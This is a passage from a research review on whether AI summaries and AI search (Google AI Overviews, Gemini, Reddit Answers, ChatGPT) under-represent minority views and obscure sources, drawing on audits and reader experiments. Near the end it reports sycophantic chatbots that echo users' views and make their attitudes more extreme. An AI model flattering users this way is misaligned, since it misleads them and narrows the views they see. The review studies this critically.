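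The DeliberationBank researchers found no clear effect of comment order when GPT-5 mini and a Qwen model summarised up to 1,000 comments. One possible reason is that the summaries did not need to name anyone. If 50 people make the same point, a model can overlook half of them and still report it. Position could matter much more for a point that only one person makes, because a model that overlooks that comment will miss the point.

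### Comparisons with human writers

AI summaries do not always under-represent minorities. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the Habermas Machine, a system they built to write statements that people who disagree might all endorse. In their experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many statements for each group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated these predictions as votes and returned the top statements for the members to rank. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote revised versions.

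To measure fairness, the researchers used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing. They then estimated a weight w for each side:

statement's position = w × minority's average position + (1 − w) × majority's average position

The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques, more than its share. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, this change moves a statement from 0.42 to 0.28, closer to the minority.

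The researchers also compared the system with trained human mediators, who could earn a bonus for statements their group preferred. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters thought the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

The setting made minority views easier to include, however, because even a minority of one is 20% of a group of five, and a statement of about 126 words has room for everybody. The developers also trained the system to win the approval of each group, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers one user, who may belong to the majority. The weights measure which side a statement leans towards, not whether it includes a minority's reasons. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic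 Deliberation?*, warn that applying the same method to large groups might produce short, bland statements.

AI statements also generally covered more of the views within a political party than the party's own press releases did in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), though the advantage varied between parties. The study used language models to simulate the lawmakers of six Swiss parties discussing 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The AI statements were at most 200 tokens (word pieces) long. Press releases are easy to beat on this measure because they usually present a party as united. The range of views also came from simulated lawmakers, who may differ from the real ones.

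Evidence from qualitative research, in which people sort interview or survey text into themes, points the other way. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a human coder found 19 themes in 291 pieces of text, while a language-model pipeline found 10 and put more of the material into a few large ones. The pipeline compared each new code with the themes it already had, so early themes may have absorbed later ideas that should have been separate. Only one person coded the text, and another might have found 12 themes, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

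### Claims that appear more than once

A summary of opinions can mention several views, but factual questions often require one answer. When documents disagree, a model could choose the claim that more independent sources support or the one that appears most often. Naphade's test with reworded copies suggested that repetition strongly influences the choice. Two other experiments more clearly separate the effect of repetition from that of agreement among sources.

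Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one version. Because the details were invented, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The researchers then added labels for invented sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

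Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This is evidence that models favour popular sources at the writing stage, separate from any advantage popular sites have in search rankings.

Repetition could overturn these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set a claim from social media against a conflicting claim from a government agency in three ways:

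| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in preference | Source the models favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Showing the table twice had a large effect even without a second user, while a second user's agreement alone had little effect. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. For one small model, extra training combined with an instruction about credibility cut the effect of repetition by about 79% in one comparison while keeping most of the preference for government sources.

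Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a newer test in which the repeated claim faced no opposition. They gave four models news reports with false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
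|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation, and telling them that the reports shared a source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate was not statistically significantly higher with three copies than with one report, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. When it was told in a note that these were rewrites of one story, its acceptance rate fell to 36%.

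With the note on identical copies, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no claims, fewer than after one unlabelled report, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. It was therefore not simply counting sources correctly. The two smaller models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three.

The models accepted false and true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were their only information. Claims that contradicted well-known facts were harder to establish. Three copies raised acceptance of these from 6–7% to 16–31% in the three larger models. Repetition therefore probably matters most for obscure subjects, where a model has little information and a reader is unlikely to notice an error. In older and smaller models, it can also override memorised facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that when a prompt contained a false statement about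 a capital city twice, models from the Pythia family followed it 85% to 97% of the time.

Copies are common in the material that AI search retrieves. Among 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matches, 82% were truly dependent, for example because they shared a wire story or an owner. Showing a model only one report from each group of copies lowered its acceptance of false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points in a simulated news stream. The method that found the copies missed all 600 articles that language models had reworded. A second method, which looked for new names and figures, caught most of those but only 17% of the cases where journalists had adapted the same source. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) proposes grouping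 documents by the belief they express when summarising them, which would be another way to limit the influence of copies.

Repetition can favour a minority. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, a social media user's claim outweighed a government agency's when the user's claim appeared twice, so a small group that publishes the same claim on many pages could gain more weight than its numbers justify. A model can also favour a rare claim without repetition. *ConflictScore* (2026), which presents a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, gives an example of an answer that relied on a claim one document supported and five contradicted. When the model received the score as feedback, it rewrote the answer to give the majority position and mention the risk raised in the other document.

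## Audits of AI search in use

In the tests of summaries, researchers chose the texts that each model read. In a product such as Google's AI Overviews, a search system chooses the texts, and outsiders cannot observe that process. Researchers therefore audit the product by sending it thousands of questions, recording the answers and links, and comparing these with the organic results for the same questions. Because links are easier to count than viewpoints are to label, most audits measure how popular the cited sites are. Their main findings on popularity seem to contradict one another.

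### Four audits of source popularity

Aral and colleagues concluded that AI Overviews link to the long tail of the web significantly less than organic results do. Kirsten and colleagues found that most of the AI systems they tested link to it more. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI systems cite less popular sites. Xu and colleagues measured how many links went to the sites that came up most often, but did not rank sites by popularity.

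| Audit | Queries | Date | AI systems compared with organic results | Measure of popularity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372, in up to 243 countries | October 2024 to November 2025 | AI Overviews | Cisco's list of the million most requested domains | Fewer links to the long tail in AI Overviews |
| Kirsten and colleagues | 4,706, in the US and Germany | September 2025 | AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity, two versions of GPT-4o | Tranco list | In the top 1,000: 38% of organic domains, 34% for AI Overviews |
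| Grossman and colleagues | 11,500, from one US city | December 2025 | AI Overviews, Gemini | Tranco list | In the top 1,000: 37.8% of organic sources, 36.5% for AI Overviews, 27.9% for Gemini |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries, in the US | March and April 2026 | AI Overviews | Share of links to the 100 most frequent sites | 72.3% of organic links, 57.1% for AI Overviews |

Cisco ranks domains by how often devices on its network look up their addresses. Tranco, a list for researchers, combines several popularity rankings, including Cisco's. The chatbots in these audits, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose sources differently.

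AI answers mostly cite different pages from those in organic results. Grossman and colleagues found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18 between AI Overviews and organic results. Jaccard similarity is the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either. With about nine links in each list, a score of 0.18 means roughly three links in common. Kirsten and colleagues found that 27% of the domains in AI Overviews did not appear among the first 100 organic results.

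### Why the results seem to clash

The choice of popularity list does not explain the clash, because by the raw counts on both lists, AI Overviews cited a slightly larger share of obscure sites than organic results did. In Aral and colleagues' data, 21.2% of the domains in organic results and 23.3% of those in AI Overviews were missing from Cisco's top million. In Kirsten and colleagues' data, 11% and 15% were missing from Tranco's.

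Aral and colleagues based their conclusion about the long tail on a different calculation. For each query in each country, they worked out the share of domains at each popularity level, then averaged those shares. Suppose one AI Overview has two links, both to famous sites, and another has 18, six of them to obscure sites. If the links are pooled, six of the 20, or 30%, go to obscure sites, but the average of the two shares, 0% and 33%, is only 17%. If every page of organic results has two obscure links out of ten, both methods give 20%. The AI Overviews then appear to link to obscure sites more often than the organic results do when links are pooled, but less often when shares are averaged.

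Real AI Overviews vary in this way. Kirsten and colleagues found that those with one or two links tended to answer short factual questions, such as what a university's motto is, while those with more than 30 tended to answer open ones, such as which jobs AI will replace. Averaging may therefore explain why the findings conflict, but confirming this would require a new analysis of Aral and colleagues' data. Both methods are legitimate, since the average describes what a typical answer offers its reader and the total describes how many links obscure sites receive.

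The mix of queries may matter too. About 89% of Aral and colleagues' queries came from three collections of questions that people had asked on Google, Bing or Quora, and many such questions have a settled answer on a well-known reference site. Grossman and colleagues also included local searches, product comparisons and debates. Location may also matter, because Aral and colleagues sent English queries from all over the world, and organic results in a small country may include little-known local sites that an AI Overview omits. Kirsten and colleagues found only minor differences between the United States and Germany, but both countries have many websites. The audits' dates explain little, since all three collected most or all of their data between August and December 2025.

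The size of the gap also depends on which links one counts. Grossman and colleagues compared the three systems on the 7,439 queries for which all of them gave sources:

| Share from the 1,000 most popular sites | Organic results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |

Organic results rank famous sites first and less famous ones lower, while AI Overviews spread famous sites more evenly through their source lists. The first few sources matter most because an AI Overview shows only three until the reader asks for more. Even so, more than a third of all sources in AI Overviews came from just 1,000 sites.

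Whether AI Overviews cite more credible sources than ordinary search results also depends on which results they are compared with. Xu and colleagues used a credibility scale from 0 to 1, on which Reuters scores 1 and Facebook 0.41. Sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, higher than the links on the full first page of results (0.62) but lower than the first organic link (0.78).

On the pages that Xu and colleagues compared, AI Overviews linked to 7,466 different sites, while the first pages of results linked to 15,383 because they had four times as many links. More than half of the sites in each group appeared only once in 40 days. A small site therefore faces less competition from the usual big sites in AI Overviews, but there are far fewer links available. The smaller number of links matters more if readers don't scroll past the AI Overview to the other results.

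When GPT-4o was allowed but not required to search, 19% of the domains it cited were missing from Tranco's list of the top million sites, compared with 11% of the domains in Google's organic results. But the cited domains that were on the list tended to be more popular than Google's, with a median rank of 1,124 compared with 2,352. Grossman and colleagues likewise found that AI Overviews and Gemini fell furthest behind organic results in citing sites ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, which are popular but not household names.

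Sources can also be concentrated because search engines favour their own sites, not just popular ones. AI Overviews cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than organic results did. The Chinese search engine Baidu favoured its own subdomains much more strongly. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* gives a Gini index (higher means more concentrated) of 0.895 for the sites in Baidu's Chinese-language overviews and 0.500 for those in Google's. Baidu's most cited site received 27.1% of references, and Google's received 6.6%.

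### Large platforms and little-known people

All of these measures treat a website as one source. Reddit is among the most popular sites in the world, but most people who post there are unknown. If an AI Overview links to a small company's blog instead of the Reddit thread in the organic results, an audit will record a more obscure source, even though the AI Overview has left out an ordinary person's post.

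AI systems link to social and community platforms much less often than organic search results do. Xu and colleagues found that sites such as Reddit, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube made up 49.9% of the links on the first page of results but 14.2% of those in AI Overviews. Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *Navigating the Shift* that 34% of Google's results for 300 consumer electronics queries came from social and community sites, compared with 8% for GPT-4o and 1% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The AI systems relied more on independent media and review sites, and some also relied more on companies' own websites.

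Lost links can include links to mainstream sources. About half of Xu and colleagues' queries were about sport, and a link to Instagram may lead to the official account of a famous football club. For product advice, though, a forum is often the only place where someone who has owned a product for five years will describe how it broke.

Chen and colleagues also tested more obscure subjects. They asked the systems which of two brands was better, using 108 pairs of famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, and 108 pairs of more specialised ones, such as the coffee equipment makers Aeropress and Chemex. The share of distinct domains among the cited sources was 74.2% for the famous brands and 68.6% for the specialised ones, so the systems used the same sites more often for specialised brands. Fewer sites write about these brands, which probably explains the difference.

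Retrieval does not fully replace what a model learned in training. When GPT-4o was given retrieved text and asked to rank well-known products such as SUVs, 16% of the names in its rankings appeared nowhere in that text. The model must have added them from memory, which favours brands that appeared often in its training data. A small manufacturer can therefore be well covered in the retrieved pages and still lose its place to a brand that none of those pages mentions.

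### Sources that answers cite but barely use

Pew Research Center found that people who saw an AI summary clicked a source inside it in just 1% of visits, so most read only the text, and an audit of links covers something few of them look at. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, examined how much of the text the cited sources support. They ran 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, through GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, Perplexity, AI Overviews and ordinary Google Search.

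For 100 queries per topic, they had a language model split each answer into single claims. They then downloaded the cited pages, cut them into passages of about 100 words, and used another model to estimate the probability that each passage supported each claim. A page's score is the average, over the claims in the answer, of the probability for its best passage. If an answer makes ten claims, a page that clearly supports six of them scores about 60%, and a page that supports one scores about 10%. The researchers compared each score with the average for all pages cited in the same answer. The table shows the difference in percentage points:

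| Type of source | AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias | +5.0 | +2.2 |
| Pages of more than 800 words | +4.6 | +3.9 |
| Government sites | −3.5 | −4.2 |
| Pages with a negative tone | −13.8 | −3.7 (not significant) |
| Pages of fewer than 200 words | −17.7 | −13.4 |
| Social media and forums | −22.1 | Almost never cited |

Wikipedia was the most cited site and also supported more of the text than other sources did. AI Overviews cited forums fairly often, but their text had much less in common with forum pages. A list of links that includes Reddit can therefore make an answer look more varied than its text is. The gap for negative pages is consistent with the book reviews Wu and colleagues collected, in which post-trained models rarely criticised anything.

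The 22-point figure is probably too high, though. A long page has more passages, so one of them is more likely to match a claim. When the researchers averaged over all of a page's passages instead of taking the best one, the gap for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1 in a smaller sample. Forum posts are often short, so the same effect may account for part of their gap. The Reddit result also comes from only 149 pages.

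The score also doesn't measure whether an answer left out a forum's distinctive point. Suppose nine claims in an answer about lawns come from encyclopedias, and the tenth, that clover is a good alternative, comes from a single forum thread. The thread scores about 10% and counts as under-used, although the answer included the thread's only distinctive point. If the answer had left out the point about clover and cited the thread for something every other page also said, the thread could have scored higher.

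Huang and colleagues also found that AI search answers used fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". These words made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. AI Overviews use a different model, so the last figure does not isolate the effect of search. With fewer tentative words, readers get fewer hints that a question is open.

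Xu and colleagues split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and looked for each claim in the full text of the cited pages. They labelled 7.0% of the claims "omitted", meaning that no cited source contained them. The label does not cover views that the sources contain and the answer leaves out. Another 2.7% of claims contradicted a cited source. The researchers did not download pages from social platforms, which may contain some of the missing support. If those pages contained all of it, the total share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

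For 1.4% of the claims, the cited sources disagreed with each other. For example, one AI Overview gave 2024 as the year of Dan Levy's film *Good Grief*, although one of its sources gave 2023. The 1.4% figure is the audit's closest measure of how often answers leave out disagreements between sources. The rate would probably be higher for contested questions than for the audit's trending topics, which were mostly about sport and entertainment.

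### Publishers that block AI crawlers

A site can also be missing because its owner wants to keep it out. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages, and a website can list the ones it wants to block in a file called robots.txt. Blocking "Google-Extended" in this file tells Google not to use the site's pages to train future Gemini models or as sources for Gemini's answers. Google says this affects neither the site's place in search results nor the use of its pages in AI Overviews.

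Google appears to respect sites' requests to block Google-Extended. Grossman and colleagues found 21 prominent publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, *Nature* and *The New York Times*, that organic results and AI Overviews each used for at least 20 queries but Gemini never cited. Gemini also never cited Facebook, TikTok, Tripadvisor or IMDb. All of these sites blocked Google-Extended, which is a simple explanation for why Gemini cited fewer popular sites than AI Overviews did. If the best-known publishers opt out, lesser-known ones take their places even when the system has no preference for small sites.

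More surprisingly, AI Overviews also cited sites that block AI crawlers less often than organic results did, even after the researchers accounted for each site's popularity and subject. They did not establish why, but one possible reason is that these publishers also limit how much of their text Google may display. Xu and colleagues note that during their audit, such general search controls were the only way publishers could restrict how AI Overviews used their pages.

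For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 randomly generated news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. The BBC, the most popular news outlet in the UK, has tried to keep AI companies from using its content. It appeared in none of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews and 36% of Perplexity's answers. *The Guardian*, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 4% for *The Telegraph*, 1% for *The Sun* and none for the *Daily Mail*.

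These newspapers also differ in politics. *The Guardian* leans left and the other three lean right, so contracts and blocking can tilt the mix of viewpoints a chatbot draws on, even if its developer doesn't intend this. The mix can also tilt away from the left. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than organic results did, although they had political ratings for only about a fifth of the domains. IPPR did not run the same queries through an ordinary search engine, so its figures show which outlets AI tools use but not how much AI has changed the mix. Its sample also included only 61 AI Overviews.

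### Different sites with the same content

Even if AI search cites more obscure sites, its answers won't necessarily contain more varied views. Suppose that 5% of pages on the 1,000 most popular sites express a certain minority view, compared with 10% of pages elsewhere. Given the shares of popular and less popular sites that Grossman and colleagues found, the chance that none of nine sources expresses the view is 47% for organic results, 46% for AI Overviews and 44% for Gemini. Even under this assumption, which favours less popular sites, the shift toward them is too small to make much difference.

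Small sites may not differ much, since many news sites publish the same wire stories and, as Druck and Smith found, many of the pages ChatGPT cites are partly AI-written.

To compare content, Kirsten and colleagues had a language model list the main concepts in the systems' combined output for each query, then checked which of them each system had covered. On average, organic results and Gemini each covered 78% of the concepts, and the version of GPT-4o that rarely searched covered 71%. When they repeated the experiment after two months, only 18% of the links in AI Overviews were the same, but coverage had barely changed. The first five organic results were usually enough for high coverage. On the queries where the systems agreed least, often because the question was vague, organic results covered 67% of the concepts and AI Overviews covered 55%.

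However, the number of concepts covered does not measure the range of viewpoints. Each AI system's overlap with the organic results was only 60% to 68%, so systems with similar totals often covered different things.

Aral and colleagues reported that AI Overviews are less varied than organic results in every category of query. They measured variety as the average distance between text embeddings, using the short extracts from each page for organic results and the sentences or bullet points of a single answer for AI Overviews. Extracts by ten authors will usually differ more than ten sentences of one connected text, whatever views either contains. The result is consistent with AI Overviews answering in one voice, but it provides little evidence about whether minority views are missing. Wright and colleagues also showed that embeddings are poor at distinguishing a statement from its denial.

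When a single obscure source changes an answer, the result may be an error. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner, and an AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won.

### Answers that open with yes or no

The wording of an answer can favour one side of a debate even when both sides appear in it. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions in their audit, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. Of the AI Overviews that appeared, 33.4% opened with a positive or negative reply. The topics included robots in the military, AI in medical diagnosis, limits on eating meat to reduce global warming, and immigration reform. Gemini opened its answers this way 5.6% of the time. Google makes both products, so the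 difference suggests that the direct opening is a design choice the company could change.

An answer can open with "yes" and then explain the case against, so the figure does not show that a third of the answers were one-sided. On some of these questions, one side also has much more support. Whether an opening "yes" is fair to a minority depends on how many people disagree and how well the answer explains their reasons, and the audit measured neither. The opening still matters for people who read only the first line.

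Kirsten and colleagues asked five AI systems 209 yes-or-no questions from real chatbot conversations and had a language model label each answer. Of the answers, 55% were affirmative, 19% negative and 26% mixed. They also labelled the top ten organic search results for each question, and all ten had the same label for only 16% of the questions. Someone who reads the results page will therefore usually see some disagreement, while about three quarters of the AI answers take one side.

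The comparison exaggerates the difference, because ten labels have more chances to disagree than one. If nine results are labelled "yes" and the tenth is labelled undecided, the page counts as divided, although "yes" would summarise it fairly. The researchers also chose questions on which another language model was nearly evenly split between yes and no.

AI answers were less stable than their confident wording implies. With randomness set to zero wherever a system allowed it, between 9% and 27% of answers changed label within five minutes, depending on the system. The figure for AI Overviews was 17%. One AI Overview correctly said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later another said that it does.

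On a question of opinion, such changes could help a minority view, as random retrieval can, but each reader would still see only one verdict and would not know that the next person might get the opposite one. Grossman and colleagues consider the inconsistency a risk for democracy because people with the same question receive different information. People who read different newspapers can also receive different information, but they know which newspaper they have chosen.

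### What Reddit's own AI search leaves out

None of these audits labelled the views in the sources and then checked which of them reached the answer. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Claire and Chandrasekharan, 2026) comes closest, using votes as a substitute. It studied Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit's discussions and writes a summary with quotations. Reddit users vote comments up or down and the scores are public, so the researchers could compare the comments the system used with all the comments in the same threads that it did not use.

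They took real posts from 20 communities that give advice on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships, and had a language model turn them into 10,000 short questions. They put each question to Reddit Answers three times and downloaded every thread that it used, a total of 14.68 million comments. The comments it selected differed clearly from the rest:

| | Selected comments | Comparison group |
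|---|---|---|
| Median score, as a percentile within the thread | 91st | 45th (comments passed over) |
| Direct replies to the original post | 92% | 53% (all comments) |
| Median time after the post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours (the remainder) |
| Score of zero or below | 0.53% | 5.1% (all comments) |

Comments that users had voted down were about ten times rarer among the selected comments than in the threads as a whole. Selected comments were also only about a sixth as likely to carry Reddit's "controversial" mark. Controversial comments have lower scores, but even among comments in the same thread with similar scores, positions and lengths, their odds of selection were about 26% lower. High-scoring comments also kept their advantage when the researchers looked only at direct replies.

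A comment can score low without expressing a minority view, since users also vote comments down for being rude, wrong or off-topic. A polite minority opinion can collect many votes. Early comments also have more time to gather votes, much as early downloads helped songs in Salganik and colleagues' music market. Still, many unpopular opinions are probably among the comments that the system leaves out. A direct test would label the position each comment takes and compare each position's share of the thread with its share of the answer. The researchers could do this with the full threads they already have.

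The system also mixes communities. A typical answer drew on posts from about seven, and only 16% to 18% of the posts came from the community where the question first appeared. For questions from the smaller communities, about two thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger ones. A question from a forum about personal finance in New Zealand may therefore get much of its answer from people who live elsewhere. Some of this would happen by chance, because most other communities are larger than a small one. For questions from the ten large communities, 62% of the posts came from smaller ones.

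Visibility affected which threads Reddit Answers found, as well as which comments it chose. Since each question came from a real post, the researchers knew of at least one relevant thread. Reddit Answers found that thread for 36% of the questions from large communities and 43% of those from small ones. Each doubling of the post's score raised the odds of finding it by roughly 16% in the large communities and 11% in the small ones. Reddit Answers was also less likely to find the thread when the community had many similar posts.

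Goyal and colleagues argue that better matches elsewhere do not explain this, because only 5% of the retrieved posts were closer to the question than the original post. The test is not quite fair, because the model had written each question from the original post.

Most of the variation between repeated runs came from retrieval. For questions from large communities, 42% of repeated runs returned the same posts. The answers were nearly identical in 90% of those cases, but almost never when the posts differed. For small communities, only 25% of the runs returned the same posts. If a view is missing from the retrieved posts, the model that writes the answer is unlikely to add it.

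The system changed how people's accounts sounded. It favored comments that were formal or told people what to do, and selected fewer about personal experience. The writing step then removed most of the remaining first-person language. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments and 0.06% of the answers. "I stopped taking it because I couldn't sleep" may become "some users report trouble sleeping", and readers can no longer tell whether one person or fifty reported it. When the experience is rare, this hides the person behind the claim and may also make the experience seem more common than it is.

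Chatbots that search the whole web cite Reddit far less. Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 the same 1,000 questions. When the models could choose whether to search, GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20.0%. Across all the tests, including those that required a search, 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) were to Reddit. The models cited sites such as those of the US tax authority and the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, much more often.

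## Experiments with readers and writers

Audits can show what an AI answer leaves out, but not whether the omission matters to the reader, who may already know the missing view or find it with a second question. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people to an AI answer, a list of links or a chat about something unrelated, and compare what they then ask, believe and write.

### Echoing and levelling

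AI answers could widen or narrow the range of opinion. In echoing, a chatbot agrees with whatever each user already thinks, which pushes people's views apart. In levelling, everyone gets much the same answer and moves toward it, so their views become more alike. The two are easy to confuse because both can reduce the number of views one person sees.

Suppose four people hold views at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. The standard deviation measures how far apart they are:

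| Effect of the AI answer | Views afterwards | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1.58 |
| Echoing: each person moves half a point outward | −2.5, −1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 2.06 |
| Levelling: each person moves a quarter of the way to 1 | −1.25, −0.5, 1, 1.75 | 1.19 |
| Uniform push: everyone moves up half a point | −1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1.58 |

If everyone's opinion shifts by the same amount in the same direction, the average changes but people remain as far apart as before. An experiment that reports only the average shift therefore can't establish levelling. It can also miss echoing, because the outward movements on the two sides cancel out in the average.

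### Searching by conversation

In the best-known early experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (*Generative Echo Chamber?*, 2024) asked 115 people in the United States to research a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Forty people used a search engine, 38 used a chatbot built on a 2023 version of GPT-4, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

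The researchers labelled every query and subtracted the share that leaned against the person's existing view from the share that leaned toward it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that showed its sources. People made about three and a half queries each, so the chatbots increased the difference by roughly half a query per person.

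The groups did not differ in their stated opinions or in the balance of arguments in their essays. However, chatbot users were more partisan in judging two new articles afterwards. On a five-point scale, they agreed with the article on their own side about 1.8 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points among search-engine users.

Part of the difference in queries may come from phrasing. Someone who types "sanctuary cities funding" into a search engine makes a neutral query, even if they then open only articles they agree with. People who write to a chatbot in full sentences reveal more of their opinion. Search-engine users were selective about what they read, opening on average 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other. Chatbot users had no list to choose from, but they spent 117 seconds on answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds on those that did not.

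*Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), a newer comparison, found no difference in what people learned from a search engine and from GPT-5 mini. Each of the 194 participants used one of the two to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and listed arguments for and against before and afterwards. The two groups added similar numbers of new arguments and explained their own positions with similar levels of reasoning.

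With about 97 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest narrowing. Most people also already know the main arguments about school uniforms. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen cite much larger experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people gained shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search. However, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports equivalent gains from the two methods in the United Kingdom.

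### Chatbots that agree with the user

Echoing is clearest when researchers design a chatbot to do it. In their second experiment, with 223 people, Sharma and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that favoured their existing view and others one that opposed it. The favourable chatbot retrieved only neutral documents and documents that supported the user's view. The tilt in queries was 42.9 points with this chatbot and 15.6 with a neutral one. The favourable chatbot's users also moved 0.27 points further in the direction they already leaned, on a six-point opinion scale, but this shift was just short of statistical significance. The opposing chatbot barely reduced the tilt, although its users wrote more balanced essays.

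Participants noticed the bias of the opposing chatbot but did not rate the favourable one as significantly more biased than the neutral one. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a similar failure to notice favourable bias in three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased. Its one-sided choice of facts changed their attitudes, while its validation made it more enjoyable. A chatbot might therefore be able to stay friendly without echoing users' views if it also gave the facts on the other side.

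It is harder to say how much ordinary chatbots echo their users' views. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. But that test concerned personal conduct, and a model that excuses a user's lie may still give both sides of a tax debate. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people and chatbots with opposing positions discussed a motion. The chatbots moved toward the user's position by 1.2 points more than in a comparison group that read fixed statements. The people moved by only 0.12 points more, which could be chance.

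*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT political statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it about other subjects. Its answers changed to suit the politics it inferred. Without any such information, they most resembled the answers it gave to left-leaning users. ChatGPT could therefore make opinions more uniform among users it has no information about, while echoing the views of users whose politics it can infer.

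An analysis by the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch suggests a levelling effect instead. It used tens of thousands of people's answers to questions about policy and society to test how the most widely used chatbots shape political conversations, and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. According to an extract in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, this held even when the chatbot knew the user's leanings. Like the ChatGPT test, the analysis was not an experiment with readers.

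### The same answer for everyone

A single AI summary can shift readers' attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about one of four debated health issues. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved toward the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether it stressed benefits or harms. That is enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

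A harm summary influenced readers 0.17 standard deviations more at the top of the page than halfway down. The difference for benefit summaries was smaller and could be due to chance. The summaries were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment measures how much a slanted answer could influence readers, not how slanted real answers are. It also reports average shifts, which could result from every reader moving by the same amount.

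In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), an experiment on health questions, people gave fewer correct answers when the AI Overview was wrong. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which even factually accurate AI summaries of history, written in reply to neutral questions, subtly shifted readers' political opinions.

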